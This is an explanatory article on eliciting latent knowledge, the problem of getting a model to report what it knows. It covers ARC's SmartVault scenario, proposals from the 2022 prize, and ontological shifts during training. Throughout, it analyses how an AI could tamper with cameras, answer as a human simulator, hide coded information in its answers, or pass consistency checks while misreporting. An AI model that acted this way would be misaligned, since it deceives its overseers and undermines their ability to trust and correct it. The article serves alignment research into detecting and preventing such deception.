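# Ontological Shifts in Learned Model Representations and Eliciting Latent Knowledge

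## What it means for a model to have an ontology and hidden knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report information that it uses internally but that its ordinary outputs do not reveal. This information is called the model's latent knowledge. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem using an imaginary vault.

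The problem is harder because nothing in a model's training guarantees that it will describe the world in human concepts, or that the concepts it has early in training will be the ones it has at the end. *ARC's first technical report*, a short notice from the Alignment Research Center that accompanied the longer work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

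### Activations, training and probes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes in. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, the layers alter those lists and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. For the text "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

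Training sets a network's weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures how wrong it was (the loss), and an algorithm called gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is a small step size. Engineers repeat this a huge number of times and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can compare checkpoints to see how the inside of a network changed. The loss depends only on the predictions, so two sets of concepts that lead to equally good predictions have the same loss.

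A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, for instance whether a noun is plural. Many features seem to correspond to directions, meaning that the activations lie further along a certain line when the property holds. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to find such a line. It takes the activations *h* and computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and training on labelled examples sets *w* and *b*. The probe does not receive the text, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

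### Concepts and beliefs

An ontology is the set of concepts, or variables, in which a person or a model describes the world. A network's world-model is the part of its computation that represents how the things it predicts come about. Asking about a network's concepts would make little sense if it predicted only from a huge store of memorised cases, which is possible in principle. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models do not work only in this way, and that internal representations drive part of their behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, cites some of the evidence for such representations: a network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board, and the Llama 2 language models contain structured representations of space and time.

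Concepts and beliefs are easiest to tell apart in a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities describing each dependence. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets as a simplified picture of both the human and the model, and they expect any real network to be messier. In this picture, the ontology is the list of variables, and the beliefs are the probabilities currently assigned to their values.

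Suppose a model has a variable for the location of a diamond, with the possible values "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". When a robber takes the diamond, the probability of "inside the vault" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, which is an ordinary change of belief. Now suppose instead that further training replaces this variable with one for each point in space, whose value is the kind of atom found there. Nothing in the vault has moved, but the model no longer represents diamonds. This is an ontological shift, a change in which concepts a model uses rather than in what it believes using the same concepts.

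The information about the diamond can survive such a shift. Someone who understood the new variables could pick out the points that are carbon atoms arranged as a diamond and see which place they are in. But a probe trained on the old variable would now be reading activations whose meaning has changed, and its user might not notice. An agent whose goals refer to the old concepts has a worse problem, which Peter de Blanc named an ontological crisis in 2011.

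A model and a human have an ontology mismatch when their concepts differ and no simple mapping leads from one set to the other. In the standard example, the model represents the world as atoms and the human sees solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't think it very likely. A model might also predict how a society will develop using principles about how ideas spread that never refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about a messy case, in which the model's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may not be anything a human would recognise as a concept.

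Even then, human questions can have right answers. A model might represent everything as constantly changing physical fields, with no variable that stands for a lasting chair. When a person asks it whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the right answer is still "yes" if nothing happened to the chair and "no" if somebody swapped it for one chosen to look the same.

### The SmartVault

ARC imagines a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its controls are too complicated for a person, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the images so far and a possible sequence of actions. Humans judge how good the forecast videos look, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast this model scores highest.

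Some action sequences produce a video that shows the diamond in place even though it is gone. The actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds plans that happen to fool its owners. They start instead from the fact that the predictor forecast the video correctly. To do that when the video results from tampering, they argue, the predictor must somehow reflect the tampering in its internal computation.

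So they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" It is trained on easy situations, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is crude, and human labellers can see what happened. They hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will still answer truthfully when the questions become hard.

Two very different reporters fit those data. The direct translator maps the predictor's internal state *z* into human concepts, T(*z*), and reads the answer off that translation, so it reports what the human should believe. The human simulator computes H(*v*, *a*), the conclusions a human would draw from the video *v* and the actions *a*, and answers from those.

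| What happens | What a human concludes about the diamond | Direct translator: "Is it in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is it in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude screen that the human notices | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the tampering leaves no visible trace | It is there | **No** | **Yes** |

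Only the upper three rows can have correct labels in the training data. In the last row, a human labeller would wrongly write "yes". On data without such mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, so the loss does not favour the honest one. If the data do include such mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. ARC then tried richer data and various penalties on the human simulator, and found a counterexample to each.

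Ontology matters because T depends on it. Learning the direct translator means learning a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and this dictionary has to contain more when the two ontologies differ more. It goes out of date if the predictor's concepts shift after it is fitted. The human simulator has neither problem, since it needs only the video and the actions.

### What "the model knows" can mean

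Saying that a predictor knows about a theft needs some defence. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge. Their working criterion identifies flagrant cases, in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. A model meets this criterion if it predicts an image of a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, but answers that the real diamond never left.

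However, a predictor can make correct forecasts without representing a theft, because it might have learned only that certain action sequences precede an unchanging picture. In an appendix, the ARC researchers therefore also consider the model's computation. They look for a feature inside the model that correlates robustly with the fact in question, and they want that correlation to cause the model's lower loss. On the particular input, the model's output should also score better in the real world than in one where its stated answer was true. This last condition seems to suit the question "Did someone tamper with the camera?" better than "Is the diamond there?", because a perfectly rigged camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there. The researchers intend these conditions as strong evidence of knowledge, not as necessary conditions for it, and they do not know how to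 test them in an arbitrary case.

Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to questions that rely on sound human concepts. Suppose a model attributes influenza to viruses, while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If they ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten people fell ill, the model should arguably answer "yes", since something real caused the pattern they call miasma. But Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer here as a clear failure of elicitation, because the concept of miasma is too poor to settle the right answer.

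Philosophers have tried to define more precisely what a belief inside a language model would be. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that asking the model is not enough, because training pushes it towards reasonable-sounding answers and its reports about its own beliefs need not come from inspecting its activations. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

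The first is accuracy. What a probe reads off the representation should mostly be true, at least on plain matters where the model ought to be right. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, as the 2023 paper shows. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false sentences run through LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", probes trained without negations managed only 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

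Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. A model that gives high confidence to "Paris is in France" should give low confidence to its denial, and swapping the two halves of a conjunction should not change the model's confidence in it. Herrmann and Levinstein use uniformity to mean that one decoding method should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. They acknowledge some weak evidence against it, since other researchers found that the direction of truth differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. The remaining condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Experimenters can test this by intervening on the model's activations. For example, they can push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether the model then advises taking a newspaper out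 into the rain.

These conditions alone do not rule out the human simulator. Experimenters can check accuracy only where they already know the truth, a restriction that also spoiled the reporter's training data. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "most Westerners believe this" can be indistinguishable from truth on any usable set of test sentences, and is coherent enough to pass the coherence tests too. A representation of what people believe is close to what a human simulator needs.

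Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models have any beliefs to elicit. The best-known statement of this doubt is *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), which holds that a bare language model does not really know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. On this view, it models which words tend to follow which, and contains knowledge roughly as an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that his point was about the proper use of the word "belief", not a metaphysical denial. On his account, the word fits a system better as it gains senses and the ability to act and to find things out.

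In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' sentences strictly speaking mean nothing, because the models lack the necessary intentions. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, they argue, depends on what the speaker intends. On this view, a reporter that printed "the diamond is gone" would have asserted nothing. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs, and ELK requires little more than that.

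The newest evidence is behavioural. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a model acts as though it has a belief. If it does, a degree of belief inferred from some of its answers should predict the others. The test covers three domains, with 500 cases in each: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model received 16 differently worded requests about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 to each case, representing the supposed degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(*z*), where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds.

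It did so fairly well for highly capable models. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly found that larger models pass more checks of whether their answers to related questions agree. A sceptic can accept these results and still object to the word "belief". A more pressing problem for ELK is that a good human simulator would also pass, because all its answers would follow from one estimate of what a human would conclude.

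Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay stable while training is still changing its weights, and in 2024 they knew of no sophisticated attempt to compare sets of beliefs across time with probes. Experiments are needed to determine whether and when the concepts themselves change during training. They are also needed to determine whether one network can hold two incompatible world-models at once, such as one of atoms and another of diamonds and robbers, and make the same forecast with either. The practical question is which methods recover what a model knows, and how far anyone can trust them in the last row of the table, where no human can check the answer.

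## The theoretical case that honest translation may lose to imitation

On training data without mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so something else must determine which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues looked for but did not find a change to the data or training objective that would guarantee the translator. Their case is a series of attempted solutions, each paired with an imagined situation in which it still produces a simulator.

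### The builder and the breaker

The method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training a reporter. The breaker replies with a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the human labellers reason. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may object that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent and ask for more detail. If the objection fails, the builder has to find a new strategy.

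The breaker's scenario can be unlikely, as long as it is coherent and physically possible. But Christiano and colleagues rule out absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", because they think ordinary training techniques would deal with those. The builder's strategy counts only if it needs little more computation than training the same AI without safeguards, since the aim is a method that can compete with unsafe ones.

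They study the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. The game also lets researchers reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and consider problems that existing models are too weak to show.

In the main test case, the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the proposed actions at their known values, then computes a joint probability distribution over all its other nodes. These include the node for the second part of the video, whose distribution is the forecast. The human labeller sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers a distribution over the nodes of the human net, and answers each question from the relevant nodes.

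Suppose the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net has a node for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever occupies it. The human node is then a simple function of the predictor's nodes. The direct translator loops over the positions, finds the diamond, checks whether its coordinates lie in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad, and sets the human node to match. The human simulator does not use the position nodes.

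A real network is unlikely to be a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that a strategy that works on messy networks should also work on a tidy one, and that the other simple test cases they tried led to similar counterexamples.

### Attempts to get better data

An obvious remedy is to collect labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitated the observer would contradict the operator's label, so training would correct it.

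The breaker responds with a better simulator, which uses human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any observer would. It therefore checks for all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It can match the operator's labels because the operator planned the trick in human concepts. It fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that the human net can't represent.

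Perhaps humans could learn about the transistors with help from AI assistants that speed up science. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification try to keep such assistants trustworthy by breaking hard tasks into pieces a person can check. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that all this works. The breaker then objects that humans may still not learn enough within the budget. Gradient descent found the predictor's knowledge without having to explain it, and explanation may take many more resources. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the second takes far more resources to train, humans will learn only part of what the predictor knows within the budget. A simulator of these better-informed humans would still miss tampering that depends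 on the rest.

The builder can try to bypass science with a speculative technique called imitative generalisation. It searches for the change to the human net that would let humans make the best predictions, and the humans then adopt that change. If the change adds nodes for transistors and leaves the "diamond" and "robber" nodes unchanged, the humans can label the difficult cases. But the net that predicts best may contain neither of those nodes. The humans could then predict the video very well and still not know how to tell from the net where the diamond is. This ontology mismatch returns them to the original problem of interpreting an unfamiliar net.

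Christiano and colleagues think people might still solve it. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the program, along with a display that showed us walking around. Discovering the program's rules might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. But there is no account of how people would recognise the right match for any net they might be given. The researchers call this task ontology identification.

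How often it would arise is uncertain. They worry more about messy mismatches than about a clean gap, such as that between atoms and solid objects, or about concepts at a higher level than ours. Their evidence was that researchers in 2021 could recognise some of the internal structures in language models but not many others. They allowed that such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet, so the evidence is a reason for concern but only a weak guide to how often the problem would occur.

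### Penalties on the human simulator

If data cannot separate the two reporters, a penalty might. Training would then minimise *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the loss on the questions, *R* measures some suspicious feature of the reporter, and λ is the penalty's weight. If both reporters have the same *L*, training favours the one with the lower *R*.

Complexity is a natural choice for *R*. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including its concepts and the relations among them. The direct translator only needs to specify how each concept appears in the predictor. However, the human model has a fixed size, while the translation can grow with the predictor.

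Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their example, the predictor represents individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. To report on an object, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells. They argue that the humans' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly.

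As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the human model used for imitation takes 10,000 entries to write down, regardless of the predictor. The reporter has to translate 20 human concepts, and each layer of abstraction between human and predictor replaces one item with ten smaller ones. After *n* layers, each concept covers 10ⁿ of the predictor's variables, so a translator that lists them all needs 20 × 10ⁿ entries. The translator becomes larger than the human model once *n* exceeds log₁₀ 500, or about 2.7.

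| Layers of abstraction | Variables per concept | Translator that lists every variable | Translator that defines each layer from the next | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | **20,000** | 600 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | **200,000** | 800 | 10,000 |

So with three layers, a complexity penalty already selects the simulator over the translator that lists everything. This depends heavily on the absence of a shortcut, as the fourth column shows. If each layer has 20 vocabulary items, each defined by ten entries in terms of the layer below, the translator needs only 200 entries per layer and stays simpler than the simulator until the fiftieth layer. The physical example in ARC's report has four layers (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields), and Christiano and colleagues concede that it could not be extended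 forever. With a tidy hierarchy, the penalty would therefore often favor the translator. The counterexample is strongest when the mismatch is messy and no intermediate vocabulary shortens the dictionary.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising, but it can still favor the simulator. The simulator has to perform inference over the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. However, even with a compact dictionary, the translator may have to read all 10ⁿ variables before it answers. If the inference problems in the training data are fairly easy, the simulator's running time is fixed, so a large enough predictor again makes translation slower. Very hard problems don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample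 less damaging than the earlier ones and leave open the possibility that a clever dataset might make imitation slow while keeping translation fast.

The translator can also start earlier than the simulator, because it can use intermediate results from the predictor, while the simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last. When measuring how much computation a reporter uses, the builder could include all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the human will see the rip.

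The breaker reverses the order of events. A careful thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes that the diamond either will be safe or will look safe. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then misses this theft.

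The builder might instead exploit the translator's dependence on a particular predictor. If the translator detects a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, it produces gibberish when attached to a predictor in which those nodes mean something else. The simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, so the builder adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever it is attached to a different one. That description can be short even if the predictor is enormous. For example, a model of physics might contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

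Checks across many inputs can reveal subtler signs of imitation. Suppose that repeatedly reading one location in memory looks harmless but helps to disable the camera. When the AI does this, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of successful tampering and an independent 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A human who doesn't understand the trick thinks tampering and a real rescue are equally likely, at 1 per cent each. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of all cases and a rescued diamond in about 25 per cent, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator's answers show no such gap, so the builder can penalise the gap.

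A more elaborate bad reporter could adjust its answers to pass the check. It would need information about where human expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to get it would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human's model might identify many of the same errors, and the predictor might be a trillion times larger than either. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large advantage. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50 per cent.

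### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample listed so far, so defeating a winning proposal required a new pessimistic assumption.

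Sam Marks proposed that the reporter should be continuous. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a picture of the diamond in each of a series of robberies. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. In the tenth, it rises between two frames of the video, so a human sees nothing wrong. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator gives almost identical answers about them. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from "the diamond is gone" in the first nine robberies to "the diamond is there" in the tenth.

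The simulator's answers jump because it infers the state of the world from the observation. Small changes in the world may produce small changes in what a camera records, but the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous. To exploit this, the builder finds pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states *z* and *z*′ are close, and penalises the reporter if its answers about them are far apart.

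Penalizing discontinuous reporters favors honest translation only if similar internal states represent similar worlds. A predictor might instead describe the world in a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the state slightly and the meaning completely. An honest reporter for that predictor has to be discontinuous, so the penalty would count against it. The builder could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but even in the world itself, a small change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favors the honest translator over the imitator.

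A more popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. It grew out of a simpler attempt to reward varied answers, since a translator distinguishes between a real diamond and a perfect fake and a simulator does not. But a simulator can vary its answers at random, using the predictor's internal state as a seed to pick one of the worlds that a human would consider consistent with the video. To prevent this, entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers with information that helps the second AI guess the predictor's activations, forecast later observations, or defend the sensors. With limited computing power, the second AI should have difficulty extracting anything from random answers.

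A dishonest reporter can still help the second AI by hiding a code in its answers. The simplest code uses wording, so that "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" convey different things. The builder can block this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. But the reporter can still encode information in its answers about facts the video does not settle. Some of these facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, are easy to exclude, but the details of a possible act of tampering are much harder. Even the answer to whether tampering occurred could become part of the code. The Alignment Research Center considered the existence of an efficient code of this sort a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

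Other entries ran into similar problems. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among those who suggested compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but not to work out what a human would see. The best compression might simulate a human and discard everything a human would not understand, although it is unclear whether anyone could compute it. Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to alter the predictor's state, for example so that the diamond is gone, and then checking whether the other answers change sensibly. A bad reporter could detect the alteration, treat it as a coded instruction, and simulate a human who reasons about that hypothetical. Other entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. This fails if a predictor acquires a fundamentally different way of making forecasts.

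### Objections to the argument

A worst case shows that a failure is possible, not that it is likely, and Christiano and colleagues largely accept this. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalise to honest answers, because the predictor already models the situation. But they don't want safety to depend on this, and they argue that experimenters can better decide what to measure if they know how a method could fail. If they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged.

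But the objection still limits what the counterexamples can establish. Several of them work only if particular conditions hold together, such as the predictor being huge but simple to describe, or the training problems being easy enough for a simulator to solve quickly. Nobody has estimated how often trained networks meet these conditions. The arguments undermine any claim that the listed strategies are guaranteed to work, but how an ordinary trained reporter would behave remains a question for experiments.

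A different objection is that a fully automatic solution would have to create information about human concepts that its inputs don't contain. Suppose a procedure takes a predictor and some correctly labelled easy cases, and returns a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no" and says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can add this case to the labelled data and run the procedure again, perhaps with a new predictor. If every round succeeds, the process stops only when the reporters together answer every case correctly.

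It seems too much to expect a procedure to extend human concepts correctly to every new case using only labels on easy cases. Suppose surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond would make no difference to its owner. Whether "healthy dog" or "same diamond" still applies after such a change seems to depend on what people care about, and labels on easy cases contain little information about that. A procedure for deciding when to stop extending a concept would probably need that information too.

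Defenders reply that the procedure need not cover such cases. The reporter can answer "ambiguous", and a planner can restrict itself to plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". In many situations, it is perfectly clear what it would mean for the diamond to be in the vault, but humans still cannot tell whether it is. Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to questions of this kind, and argue that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The repeated procedure also makes the strong assumption that a suitable predictor exists at every round, and nobody has shown that the process would reach its end point. The objection does make it doubtful that a method could extend human concepts without limit, but ELK does not require this. It remains hard to say how a reporter would recognize ambiguous cases, since the dog's owner might never have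 heard of mirror-image molecules.

The remaining objection concerns the direct translator itself, which is a dictionary from human words to parts of the predictor. Human labels are the only check on this dictionary, and many different interpretations can make the same sentences true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. A large predictor has many parts from which to build one. Training might therefore produce a dictionary that links "diamond" to the wrong part of the network but makes everything the teacher said about diamonds true. The reporter would then translate faithfully by its own dictionary and still repeat the teacher's mistakes.

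More data and a complexity penalty should remove dictionaries that work by coincidence, but they may not remove a reporter that has learned a general procedure for constructing a suitable interpretation for each new answer. Christiano and colleagues warn that when translation is very complicated, a reporter could easily "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for. They prefer to respond by examining why a reporter's answers agree with one another. For example, its answers might imply that a diamond present after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. The answers might agree because the predictor has a neuron for each fact and a strong connection between the two, or because the reporter searched for a story that a human would find consistent. Only the first explanation is evidence of translation, but the researchers admit that they cannot yet define such reasons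 precisely.

A more practical suggestion is to have people who study the insides of networks follow the predictor as it learns, and to train the reporter on their judgements. They could identify each concept when it first appears, while the network is still simple, and track it as the network grows. This would tie the dictionary to the predictor's structure, as long as no concept changes so abruptly that they lose track of it.

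## The theoretical case for shifts and coexisting world-models

Following a concept through training works only if the network changes in steps small enough to follow. Some entrants to the 2022 prize (Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas) built a training method on this assumption. The Alignment Research Center rejected the assumption with a short counterexample, in which a predictor changes smoothly while its honest translator has to change in one large jump.

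### A reporter that grows with the predictor

The entrants proposed to save a sequence of gradually stronger predictors, M₁ to M_N, and to train a reporter for each, R₁ to R_N. The penalty would depend only on how much each reporter differs from the one before it, not on the reporter's total complexity.

The first predictor would be so simple that translating its state is the easiest way to answer questions, so its reporter, R₁, should be honest. Each later predictor differs only slightly from the last, so an honest reporter needs only a slight revision. Turning it into a human simulator would mean adding the whole human model, however little the predictor has changed. If the predictors are close enough, revising the honest reporter is always a smaller change. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, because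 staying honest takes only small updates.

Suppose the first honest translator has a complexity of 100 units, each new predictor adds 50, and a human simulator has a complexity of 400. After 18 updates the translator has grown to 1,000 units, but a penalty on added complexity has favoured it at every update, because 50 is less than 400. A penalty on total complexity would have favoured the simulator from the seventh update, when the translator reached 450. The sequence therefore handles a dictionary that grows without limit, provided that it grows gradually.

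### Two ways to run the Game of Life

It may not grow gradually if the predictor acquires a second prediction mode, a fundamentally different way of computing the same forecast. ARC's example is the Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells it also uses in its argument about complexity.

One mode works with cells, storing the whole grid and applying the rules at every step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The other mode works with objects such as gliders, and stores only each object's type and position. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted by one cell along a diagonal. If a glider is at (4, 10) at step 30, the object mode adds one to each coordinate and puts it at (5, 11) at step 34. To look 100 steps ahead, it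 adds 25 to each coordinate, while the cell mode applies the rules 100 times.

The modes give the same predictions for a lone glider in empty space but can give different ones for a collision. Christiano and colleagues listed objects that imaginary people in this world might recognise. When two of these objects collide, they become an "active" region, which grows and shrinks at random and sends out a glider on 2 per cent of steps. Someone who thinks in these terms can give only rough odds for what comes out of a collision, whereas the cell mode can calculate it.

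There is no obvious method halfway between the two, since half a rule about gliders combined with half a neighbour count does not forecast anything. But a network can run both and average the results:

p = (1 − w)p₁ + w p₂

Here p₁ is the probability from the object mode, p₂ is the probability from the cell mode, and w is the weight on the cell mode. Suppose the object mode gives a 10 per cent chance that a sensor beyond a collision will detect a live cell, and the cell mode gives 95 per cent. The combined forecast is 10 per cent when w is 0, 10.85 per cent when w is 0.01, 52.5 per cent when w is 0.5, and 95 per cent when w is 1. The forecast changes smoothly with w, even though the network has switched from one way of describing the world to another.

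Training can push w up from zero even when the new mode is usually worse. The standard loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true outcome, and a little weight on the new mode lowers the average loss if the ratio p₂/p₁ averages more than 1. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the new mode gives the true outcome a probability of 0.2 and the old mode gives it 0.8, while in the tenth case the new mode gives it 0.8 and the old mode 0.1. The average ratio is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.025, so w starts to rise. A new mode can therefore gain weight by doing well on rare cases that the old one predicts badly, such as collisions.

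### What the new mode does to the reporter

Suppose the predictor at first tracks objects, much as the humans do, and its translator has reached 1,000 units when the cell mode appears. Suppose also that translating the new mode honestly, with a cell pattern for every object people might ask about, takes another 1,200 units. A human simulator still takes 400 units.

| Change in the predictor | Cost of staying honest | Cost of adding a simulator | The penalty favours |
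|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 18 small changes | 50 | 400 | Honesty |
| Cell mode appears with w = 0.01 | 1,200 | 400 | Simulation |
| Cell mode has reached w = 0.5 | 1,200 | 400 | Simulation |

Saving more predictors between w = 0 and w = 0.5 does not help, because the dictionary for the cell mode has the same number of entries whether that mode contributes 1 per cent of the forecast or half of it.

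At w = 0.01 the reporter might not cover the new mode at all, because doing so would hardly improve its answers. But this only postpones the problem. If covering the new mode is worth 4,000w units in training, then as w grows, a simulator becomes worth adding at w = 0.1, before a translator does at w = 0.3.

The old translator stays in place because keeping it has no downside. ARC therefore expects a reporter that switches between translation and simulation depending on how the predictor represents the relevant fact. In the vault, it might correctly report a theft that the predictor represented in terms of objects but deny one represented in terms of cells. Tests on the first kind of theft would not reveal the reporter's failure on the second.

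The reporter's honesty about the old mode may also become less secure. The 400 units that a simulator would require had protected it, but the reporter now has a simulator. The next time the object mode changes, updating its translator will take another 50 units, while sending questions about that mode to the existing simulator might take fewer.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the predictor acquires the new mode all at once. If the predictor acquired it in 24 pieces, each needing 50 units of translation, honesty would win every time, as it did before. ARC argues that there may be no intermediate stages *between* two modes, but that doesn't rule out a network assembling the second one bit by bit. The assumption is reasonable in the Game of Life, though, because the rules for cells are very short. A network that has learned them can simulate every object at once, so its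 translator needs the whole dictionary immediately. A translator could more easily keep up with a mode made up of many separate facts.

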